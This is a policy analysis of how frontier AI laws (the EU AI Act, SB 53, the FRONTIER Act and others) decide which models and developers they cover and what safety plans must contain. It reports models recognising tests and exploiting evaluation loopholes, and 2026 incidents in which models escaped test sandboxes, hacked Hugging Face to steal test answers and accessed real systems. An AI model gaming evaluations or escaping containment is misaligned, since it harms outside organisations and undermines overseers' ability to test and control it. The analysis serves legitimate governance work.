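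When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and its reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a developer has made a model available to 10,000 registered business users there. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and a developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

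This capability test sets no threshold. It also compares a model with the most advanced models of the day rather than measuring how dangerous it is. A model that was mediocre at everything except virology might do serious harm and still fall well short of the most advanced models. The Annex does mention biological sequences among the inputs to consider, so the Commission would have some basis for designating such a model, but the developer would have a reasonable argument against it.

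### How far to trust a test result

A test score depends on the tester's effort as well as on the model. Suppose a model completes a hacking task on 5% of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten tries about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10), and in fifty tries about 92% of the time. If the law set the threshold for coverage at 50%, the model would fall below it with ten tries and far above it with fifty, so a developer that hoped to avoid coverage would stop at ten.

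Chance makes the result even less certain. On a test of 40 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 50% will score between about 35% and 65% 19 times out of 20.

Better tools and prompts raise scores too. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed such improvements and found that most raised benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. On that estimate, a well-equipped model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26. A regulator would therefore have to specify the test, the tools, the number of attempts and the reasoning time, and keep revising all of them.

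Models may also recognize when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The study did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and concluded that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

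The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 started with a loophole of this kind. OpenAI had removed its models' guardrails to measure their full abilities in a sealed environment. To get a better score, a model found previously unknown software flaws, escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. The score was worthless, but the attack revealed a great deal about the model's hacking ability.

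Another weakness is timing. The full test can only be run on a finished model, which staff may already be using. Testing partly trained versions gives some warning. Results also go out of date when the developer later fine-tunes the model or connects it to new tools.

Better legal drafting could at least remove the incentive to test lazily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make weapons. A statute could likewise impose duties unless the developer's tests rule out the ability, so weak testing would leave the developer bound by them. However, the duties would also cover some harmless models, since it is harder to prove that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one.

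A capability test is therefore better suited to tightening the duties of companies already under supervision than to finding companies that need supervising. The EU's designation power is a useful supplement because it does not depend on developers volunteering their test results.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose covering a company once its yearly spending on AI research and development passes a level such as $1 billion. Individual models would play no part in the test. Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale, and Dean Ball has since joined OpenAI.

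They argue that many of the most serious risks come from how a company works as a whole. Its security determines whether thieves can steal a model's weights, and its managers decide how much to rely on an unreleased model to build the next one. Bank regulators similarly examine a bank's capital and controls without approving each loan.

This approach closes several of the gaps in a compute threshold. A company would still be spending the money if it trained a large teacher model privately and sold only the student, or if it relied on heavy inference. The company also knows its budget before training begins, so the government still gets the early warning that makes a compute threshold attractive.

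The main weakness of a rule based on company spending is that it can miss a small company with a dangerous model. Ord estimates that the cost of training a model to a given ability falls by a factor of about four each year, which suggests that there will be more such companies. At that rate, an ability that takes a $200 million training run today would take a $12.5 million run in two years. A spending rule would miss most companies that could afford the cheaper run.

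*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Fei-Fei Li led with Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, considered a wider set of tests. It grouped them by whether they are based on the developer, resources such as the compute used to develop the model, the model's properties, or its effects, such as its number of users. It compared them on how early a developer can know the result, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it.

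The California group advised against generic measures of company size because a huge company may do little frontier work and a small one may build a very capable model. The group considered compute the most attractive of the cost measures but wanted lawmakers to combine it with other measures for most purposes. It found test results and observed impact promising for safety rules, though practical problems remained.

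The group's objection applies more strongly to revenue or headcount than to Ball and Ramakrishnan's measure, which is spending on AI research. Their measure excludes huge companies that do little AI research, but it doesn't address small companies with capable models.

### The revenue tests in state law

SB 53 partly follows the California group's advice. It combines compute with a second measure, but that measure is revenue, a generic indicator of company size. A "large frontier developer" must have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Developers above 10^26 operations with less revenue still have duties, but lighter ones, so the generic measure does less harm than it would as the sole test.

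New York and Illinois use the same structure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three states' laws as enacted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* confirms that the state laws apply a revenue condition only to large developers.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry about a "regulatory cliff", with companies staying just below 10^26 operations or arranging their business to keep revenue under $500 million. The revenue half of that worry seems overstated. A company would have to give up or postpone sales to stay under the line, which makes sense only if it is already very close. Splitting the business in two wouldn't help much, because these laws generally count affiliates' revenue too.

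*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces as it puts SB 53 into practice. The law also calls for regular recommendations on whether to update its definitions.

In Massachusetts, two competing tests for a large developer appeared in 2026. The Senate text uses annual gross revenue above $500 million, with no spending test. *Amendment #166 to H5562*, a House proposal, would have counted a frontier developer as large if, in the preceding calendar year, it had more than $500 million in revenue from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

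A carmaker that trains a frontier model for its own factories, and has $50 billion in car sales and no AI sales, would count as large under the Senate text. Under the House amendment, it would count as large only if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI. The amendment comes closer to measuring involvement in AI, but someone would have to decide which revenue AI produced, which is hard when a company builds a model into its search engine or office software.

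The House passed its bill without any frontier AI provisions, so the spending test is in neither chamber's version. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that negotiators from both chambers have had the wider economic development bill since July 30 and that it will lapse if they don't finish by January 5.

The Senate text would have the attorney general recommend updates to the definitions every year. The criteria are much like those of the California group, covering whether developers can know early that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. One stated aim is for "large" to apply to "well-resourced frontier developers", but revenue is a poor measure of a developer's resources when investors are funding it.

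### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The July text of the FRONTIER Act measures both revenue and spending. It has three tiers, and a company can be in one only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
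| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The large and very large tiers require both amounts, and a company's figures include those of its affiliates. $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of SB 53's threshold, so spending is the condition that matters for most companies. The top tier probably contains about five companies.

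Under the bill, the totals are recalculated on the first day of each month. If a company has already spent $1.5 billion on AI, launches its first product in January and takes in $60 million by the end of March, it counts as large from April 1. Under SB 53, it would stay in the group with lighter obligations until the following January, even if it took in $2 billion in the meantime.

The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it. A company can't shrink the total by recording a data center as an investment instead of an expense. But it may still have to divide the cost of chips used both to train models and to serve customers, and a company whose total is near $1 billion would have a reason to assign more of that cost to serving customers.

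The federal definition of an affiliate may cause more trouble. It refers to control "through an intermediary", so on a literal reading it excludes a parent that owns an AI laboratory directly. The Massachusetts text covers both direct and indirect control. A court might well read the federal wording to include direct control too, but a few extra words would make this explicit.

The Under Secretary could raise the dollar amounts, like the compute threshold, but not lower them. The amounts could therefore keep up with inflation, but they could not be reduced if dangerous models became cheaper to build.

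### Two invented developers under each law

Alder, a hypothetical developer, has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Over three years it has earned $30 million and spent $2 billion on AI. The largest model from Birch, a second hypothetical developer, was trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, and tests show that it can give expert help with a biological weapon. None of the American texts would cover Birch, whatever its revenue.

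| Law or bill | Company-size or cost condition | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training cost above $100 million | Probably none | None |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Revenue above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Lighter duties | None |
| Massachusetts Senate text | Revenue above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Lighter duties | None |
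| Massachusetts House amendment | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion, in one year | Depends on when it spent the money | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | Revenue above $50 million for any duty | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The tiers above | Lighter duties | None |

The European results assume that both companies offer their models in the EU. For SB 1047, at Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million per 10^26 operations, Alder's training run would cost about $84 million, which is below the bill's cost condition despite Alder's other spending.

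Under the Massachusetts House amendment, whether Alder counts as large depends on how its $2 billion in spending is spread over the three years. It would be large in the following year if it spent $400 million in each of the first two years and $1.2 billion in the third, but it would never be large if it spent the money evenly. The FRONTIER Act avoids this oddity by using a 36-month total, but it still exempts Alder from the large tier because Alder's revenue is $20 million too low.

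The Great American AI Act draft would not have covered Alder. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the draft, unlike the state laws, counted a company as even an ordinary frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was in a similar financial position to Alder when the draft came out. It had raised more than $3 billion and had no product on sale. Outsiders do not know whether it has trained a model above 10^26 operations.

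The July bill removed that minimum, so Alder must publish a report when it deploys a model and report critical safety incidents. The Commerce Secretary could also issue an emergency order against its model. But registration with the government begins at the large tier. If Alder used its model only internally and had no incident to report, the government might not know the model existed.

It is unclear whom the revenue condition is meant to protect. It exempts only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and sold very little, and a company with that much to spend is not a struggling startup. Dropping the condition from the large tier would cover Alder without affecting any company that spends less than $1 billion.

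Birch is a harder case. The American texts attach their duties to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so Birch's test result does not trigger them. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers have the same limit, with a narrow exception for models derived from one already under an order. The Massachusetts Senate text lets frontier developers voluntarily report incidents involving smaller models, but Birch is not a frontier developer.

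The EU covers Birch because 4 × 10^25 operations is above its lower compute threshold, a reason unrelated to biology. Had Birch used 6 × 10^24, the Commission would have had to learn about the test and then designate the model under Annex XIII. An American law could reach Birch by similarly letting an agency designate a model below 10^26 and requiring any developer to report a test result showing a listed dangerous ability. That requirement would give Birch a reason not to run the test, so the agency would also need the authority to test the model itself.

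## The case for regulating use instead of models

Compute, capability and company size all describe a model or its developer. Several prominent researchers think the law should instead regulate how people use AI. If a hospital used AI to read scans, the hospital and the maker of the software would have legal duties, while the developer of the underlying model would have few or none.

### The electric motor argument

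The fullest version of the argument is the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, which Ng, a co-founder of the online course company Coursera, gave to a US Senate forum soon after President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Ng compares judging an AI model by its training compute to judging an electric motor by its horsepower. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could run a dangerous medical device or the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. He concludes that it makes sense to regulate medical devices and weapons but not motors.

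Ng wants regulation to start when someone builds a technology into an application. He calls the motor a technology and the blender or car built around it an application. Similarly, a model that engineers are still testing and no customer can use is a technology. It becomes an application once someone builds it into software with a purpose, such as medical diagnosis.

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that a developer can't simply build safety into a model. A phishing email, for example, may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails at all. Similarly, most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would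 be about synthetic biology in general. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

Safety engineers have traditionally focused on how a system will be used, too. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads and speeds, whereas work on frontier AI usually examines a model apart from any specific use.

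Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has held a similar view for years. The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021) reports that he told an interviewer he generally preferred to regulate applications rather than technology. In January 2026 he gave the same advice to a British parliamentary group, which CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026) quotes. He wanted rules wherever deployed AI might greatly affect people's rights, but none on research and development, because he expected large companies to capture the regulator.

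The motor analogy holds best when the danger comes from the setting, as with phishing or a bad diagnosis. It is weaker when a better model makes an attacker more capable. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, volunteers' weapons plans scored about 2.5 times as high with a model's help. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the hard parts are obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work, which the trial didn't test. Cullen O'Keefe's answer to them, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, takes the sensible middle position that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that the task is to decide where each belongs.

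### Who would have duties

Regulating use would still create a lot of law, but most of it would apply to organizations that never train a frontier model. Ng proposed the measures in the first four rows below, and Narayanan and Kapoor proposed the rest.

| Setting | Who would act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Manufacturers | Make the product safe and its claims true |
| Lending | Makers and users of underwriting software | Avoid discrimination |
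| Self-driving cars | Carmakers | Make the vehicle safe |
| Chatbots and platforms with many users | The companies that run them | Give agencies, academics and journalists the data to spot problems |
| Hosting any model, open or closed | The host | Monitor and report misuse |
| Synthetic biology | Suppliers and government | Screen orders and track dangerous materials |
| Schools, hospitals and power grids | Operators, with public help | Use AI to find and fix security flaws |

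Ng would tighten the duties as an application reaches more people, because a chatbot with 100 million users can do more harm than a research project with 100. His approach would spare small companies, much as a revenue test does. In an August 2024 article for Time, he cited a Senate bill against sexual deepfakes and federal guidance on fake product reviews as examples of good rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on defense. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, excerpted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), likens AI to electricity and objects to treating it as "a separate species". A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that they oppose only what they consider overly aggressive safety laws, such as SB 1047, and that their argument allows laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

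The Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* contrasts resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands. Nuclear nonproliferation works partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The paper estimates that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restricting release can't delay the spread of dangerous abilities much longer than that.

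Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software security. For years, free automated tools have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers could download the tools too, but defenders gained more because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, with teenagers knocking major websites offline, and they expect trouble for hospitals and small agencies this time.

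The weak point of the plan is its reliance on government. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the federal government is bad at this. Passing and enforcing a law that binds five or ten developers is much easier than running a program to secure thousands of hospitals. The two approaches are also compatible, since delaying a model's release by a few months helps defenders who use the time to fix their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point about testing models before release, which they consider a fairly mild measure.

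### Newsom's veto message

The argument for regulating use had its greatest political success when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

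That complaint seems inconsistent with the bill. Newsom himself said its duties fell on developers of large models and on the companies that supplied their computing power. Before training began, a developer had to have a written safety plan and be able to shut the model down fully, according to the bill's text as quoted by Digital Trends. A travel company that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would apparently have had no new duties.

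Newsom also warned that small, specialized models might be just as dangerous as large ones, so a law aimed at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". This is a good objection to using compute and cost to decide which models a law covers, but the remedy is to cover more models rather than to regulate use. Rules for high-risk environments, as the term is ordinarily understood, would miss someone who asks a chatbot at home how to grow a pathogen.

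In the message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable penalties for bad actors. He also pointed to more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

Fortune (2024) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, wanted a future bill to focus only on AI in high-risk settings. Coverage under SB 53, which he signed a year later, still depends on compute and revenue, so the best-known argument for the veto had little effect on the law that followed.

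### Open-weight models

Models whose weights anyone can download are the hardest case for both camps. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for misuse, suspend accounts, fix faults and switch the model off. A developer that publishes them loses these controls. Before release, it still decides what to train the model on, how to test it and whether to publish it. It can also attach license terms, but it has no practical way to enforce them against someone running a private copy or to stop that person from fine-tuning away the model's refusals.

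In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Fei-Fei Li (2024) made open models central to her case against SB 1047. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if its developer had to be able to shut it down, and that universities would suffer most because their students and researchers depend on open models. She also thought it unfair to hold developers liable for misuse they could not foresee, and criticized the bill for ignoring bias and deepfakes.

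Her objection to the "kill switch" was already out of date. TIME reported the next day that amendments had exempted developers from the shutdown duty once a model left their control, and had limited their liability when others significantly modified it. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus added that developers did not have to predict every use but did have to put reasonable safeguards in place against listed harms such as mass casualties and large cyberattacks.

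SB 1047 would still have placed a heavy burden on an open-weight developer, which would have had to test its model and give reasonable assurance that it would not pose an unreasonable risk of those harms. A company with a hosted model could have cited its monitoring and account bans as part of that assurance, but an open-weight developer would have had to rely almost entirely on the model itself, knowing that others could modify it.

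Bengio (2024), in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, accepted that this would be demanding. He wrote that for much more advanced open models, a developer could not comply just by banning illegal activity in its terms of service. He cited an open model that people were using on a huge scale to make child sexual abuse images, against its developer's terms, and nobody could take it back. So Li was wrong about the shutdown rule but had a point about the burden, because the only safe way for the developer of a very capable model to comply might be not to publish it.

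Li and Bengio both had connections to the fight over the bill. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against it, had funded Li's startup, and Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's article. Li is less committed to regulating use than Ng or LeCun, since the California group she later helped lead accepted compute as part of a test for what a law should cover.

Narayanan and Kapoor would judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. With a larger group of researchers, they found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but a substantial risk in sexual images made without consent. The first finding dates from 2024 or earlier and needs rechecking now that Anthropic has restricted a model because of its skill at finding such flaws.

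LeCun sees a greater danger in closing models off. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, which Doug Belshaw transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he said people would increasingly get their information through AI assistants, and a handful of American and Chinese companies should not control them. He called the security fears widely overstated and compared limits on access to limits on the printing press in the 15th century. He is also promoting Project Tapestry, which aims to train a shared open model across many countries.

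An American law has limited power over open models. If a Chinese developer publishes weights that are a few months behind the frontier, Americans can download them whatever Congress requires of American companies. That is a reason to invest in defenses. There is still a case for testing the first model to have a dangerous ability, because those few months may be the only warning defenders get.

### Harms with no regulated user

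Rules on use work only if there is someone to obey them. A hospital or bank has reason to comply because its regulator can find it and it could lose its license. A criminal who uses a model to write malware is already breaking the law and will ignore any duties for deployers. When a model acts on its own, there may be no user to hold responsible.

In their 2024 letter on SB 1047, Bengio, Russell and their co-signers worried about AI "developed without sufficient care and oversight". TIME reports that they listed autonomous agents acting without human oversight among the risks. Their concern therefore began with development, well before any customer was involved, and the bill's duties also began at that stage.

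Internal use widens this gap because the model has no outside user. In 2024, harm to outsiders from an unreleased model was mostly a prediction, but several cases became public in July 2026.

OpenAI blamed the break-in at Hugging Face on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. A day earlier, the company had disclosed that another pre-release model had escaped from an isolated test environment whose only permitted link was to an internal service that fetched software packages. By the end of the month, OpenAI had found that the Hugging Face attack affected more outside services than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

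Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that its models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorized access to real systems during pre-deployment tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet.

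By Ng's definition, the unreleased models in these cases were still technology. They got into other organizations' computers while engineers were testing them. A law that applied only to finished applications would have placed no safety duties on either developer for those models. General laws against hacking might still apply, but they were not written to make companies contain their experiments.

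Someone who favors regulating use could answer that Anthropic's case shows that the setting matters, since the model reached real systems through a connection that should not have existed. A government could regulate high-risk testing as an activity by requiring secure test environments, much as it does for laboratories that handle pathogens. This is reasonable, but the rule would apply to frontier developers before they release a model, which is a large part of what Bengio and Russell want.

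The incidents show that a model can damage outsiders before its developer deploys it, but they are much weaker evidence of catastrophe. The harm was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) says the attackers took no customer data, although KQED described that as still unclear.

Later reporting suggests that the problem is wider. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) covered investigations by OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers, though the count is little indication of how serious each incident was. Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. Employees' fears are not a measure of the danger,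 but they point to a further gap. A law whose obligations begin at deployment will never apply to a model that a company considers too dangerous to release but keeps using internally.

### Where the camps agree, and what still divides them

Recent federal proposals combine both approaches. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation explains that the July FRONTIER Act would set federal rules on audits, incident reports and disclosure for catastrophic risks, and would generally leave the states to regulate how people deploy and use AI. The Commerce Secretary could use the bill's emergency power against a model still in development. King supports the bill but thinks models may eventually stop being the right thing to regulate, because so much depends on how customers adapt them.

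The newer bills go further in regulating what developers do internally. In *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026), Hashim and colleagues report that under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment. They add that the revised FRONTIER Act includes a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains more powerful successors by itself. That process would not involve a hospital, bank or other outside user.

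Advocacy groups have asked for the same combination. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations called for mandatory independent evaluation before internal and external deployment, and for states to keep the power to add their own rules. Kapoor and Narayanan accept transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They oppose licensing and restrictions on open weights, so they mainly disagree with the MONITOR Act's approach.

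Some of the remaining disagreements are about facts. Better experiments could show how much a model helps with the physical work of making a weapon. Ng compares this work to winning an Olympic medal, which remains very hard even though good advice is easy to get. Experience will also show whether AI favors attackers or defenders. Ng expects defenders to benefit when flaws become easier to find, but he concedes that a regional bank could lose to a foreign government with better AI.

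Loss of control is harder to measure. In his Senate statement, Ng roughly estimates the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century at 1 in 10 million. He multiplies the chances that a leading system adopts a goal involving human extinction (1 in 1,000), that other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it (1 in 100), and that the system gains the means to carry it out (1 in 100).

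He offers this to illustrate a method, and it is useful because it shows which assumptions to dispute. Each later estimate has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, and a system that had escaped its developer's control would probably be better than most at avoiding detection. Raising all three estimates tenfold gives 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000, which is a thousand times higher. The July escapes are a reason to raise the first estimate somewhat, though they served only to improve a test score.

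Better evidence would not settle who should pay for the misuse of AI. Ng thinks it is unfair to hold a motor maker responsible for a bomb that someone else builds, and Kapoor and Narayanan object to restricting companies that are not directly responsible for an attack. But regulating use moves much of the cost to hospitals, schools and taxpayers, who have to defend themselves against tools that others profit from. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged this in 2024, writing that developers should morally bear some of the cost but that the law had no way to make them. Bengio wants the public to decide democratically how much risk from open models is worth taking, so that the most reckless company does not decide for everyone by releasing its model first.

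## Written safety plans and the level of safety they must reach

The most common duty in frontier AI laws is to write a safety framework, a developer's plan for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risk. CSIS compared six state bills, the EU's code of practice, the commitments that 20 companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic. Under all nine, developers write a plan, publish it in some form, assess each model's risks, and take steps to reduce them. The nine differ much more on how safe a model has to be.

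### What goes into a plan

Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act is a good guide to what these plans contain. The July text requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that applies to all its frontier models. A company that published its framework but didn't follow it would be breaking the law.

The plan starts with risk thresholds, which the developer chooses and uses to judge whether a model has an ability that could pose a catastrophic risk. One company might act when a model doubles novices' scores on a weapons-planning exercise, while another might wait for a fivefold increase. The plan must also explain how the developer checks its models against the thresholds.

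The company then has to explain how it uses the results to decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. But the bill doesn't require a rule for when the company must stop. A plan that lets executives release a model after reading alarming results would seem to qualify, as long as it described that process.

The bill's section on mitigation has a drafting flaw. The bill twice refers to "such mitigation", but no item requires the company to explain how it reduces the risks it finds, as an item in SB 53 does. A court would probably infer this requirement because the bill's definition of a framework includes protocols to "mitigate catastrophic risks", but Congress could fix the flaw with one sentence.

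Plans must also cover the security of unpublished model weights. CSIS found security measures in every text it compared except Anthropic's proposal, and called the omission surprising. Finally, plans must cover how the company follows recognized standards, uses outside assessors, responds to critical safety incidents, makes sure its staff carry out the plan, and keeps the plan up to date.

A company must review its plan at least once a year but decides for itself whether to change it. After a significant change, it has 30 days to publish its reasons. A company could raise a threshold on March 1, release a model the next day that would have crossed the old threshold, and wait until March 31 to explain the change. Requiring the explanation before the change takes effect would prevent this delay with little extra work.

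New entrants also get some time before their first plan is due. The deadline is a year after the law passes or 90 days after the company first counts as large, whichever is later. Once the law had been in force for a year, a company that became large on April 1 could release a powerful model in May and not publish its plan until the end of June.

In the public version, the company could black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety. It would have to explain each redaction and send the full version to the Under Secretary of Commerce.

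### What the state laws and the EU code add or leave out

The federal list closely follows state law. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act with the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and found much the same plan in all four, including the yearly review and the 30-day rule for changes. Illinois differs mainly in requiring large developers to hire outside auditors, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act only require them to disclose whether they used any.

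SB 53 requires plans to explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The FRONTIER Act does not list this among the required contents of a plan, though it separately requires large developers to send the government regular summaries of these risks. SB 53 also prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its plan. The ban on false statements in section 4 of the FRONTIER Act covers only the reports that accompany new models.

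The biggest federal addition is a power to regulate the plans themselves. Within 180 days of the law's passage, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for every item in section 4 and review them each year. Depending on who is Under Secretary, these rules could specify which tests companies must run or only how they must format the document.

The EU code's safety and security chapter has stricter requirements for what a safety plan must contain. It applies to models that pose a systemic risk under the AI Act. A company can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then show the European Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

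Under that chapter, a company must define tiers of risk in measurable terms, usually as model abilities. It must include at least one tier that its models have not yet reached and estimate when they will reach it. It also has to justify where it draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it can't develop, release or use the model until it has reduced the risk. American state laws do not require a plan to contain such a stopping rule.

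The code requires less public disclosure. A company must send its full plan to the Commission's AI Office, but it has to publish a summary only where that would help to assess or reduce the risks. European regulators can question the company's reasoning in detail, while journalists and outside researchers may learn more from its Californian filing.

### How safe is safe enough

Two laws could require plans with identical headings and still allow very different models onto the market. The levels of safety in the main texts are:

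| Text | Level of safety | Who decides what it means | Does falling short bar release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Courts | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Courts | Yes |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Whatever the company's plan promises | The company | Only if the plan does |
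| EU code | Risks the company can justify as acceptable | The company, under Commission supervision | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Licensed assessors | Not directly |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Reasonable steps to prevent harm | Undecided | Undecided |

"Reasonable care" is an old standard from negligence law. In a well-known American version from 1947, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. SB 1047 applied this standard to frontier models before anyone was hurt. What counts as reasonable changes as better safeguards become available, so the standard adjusts to new technology without an amendment. But a developer may not know what the standard requires until a court rules, and no court has much experience judging frontier models.

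New York's RAISE Act originally barred a large developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and replaced most of the bill's text with language modeled on California's SB 53. Like SB 53, the New York law now requires a company to follow its own published plan.

That standard gives companies a reason to write vague plans. For example, one company might promise not to release any model that more than doubles novices' scores on a weapons-planning exercise, while another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards". If both then release models that raise scores by a factor of 2.5, only the first has broken its promise, although the models are equally dangerous. A cautious lawyer at the first company would recommend a looser plan next year, and SB 53 allows the change as long as the company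 publishes its reasons.

### The Senate's duty of care

In September 2026, Senate negotiators John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar returned to the standard of reasonable care. Their proposal would have created a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most capable models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026).

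Three days later, a second article reported that the commerce secretary would be able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products (Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Neither article could report what would count as "reasonable", and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that the senators had not published a text.

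The two descriptions are compatible, but they could lead to different laws. A company can design a product with the goal of preventing catastrophe and still design it badly. Proof of reasonable steps is a stronger requirement because an official can compare the company's precautions with those of its competitors. The official would also examine the precautions before anyone is harmed, whereas a court in a negligence case usually examines them afterward.

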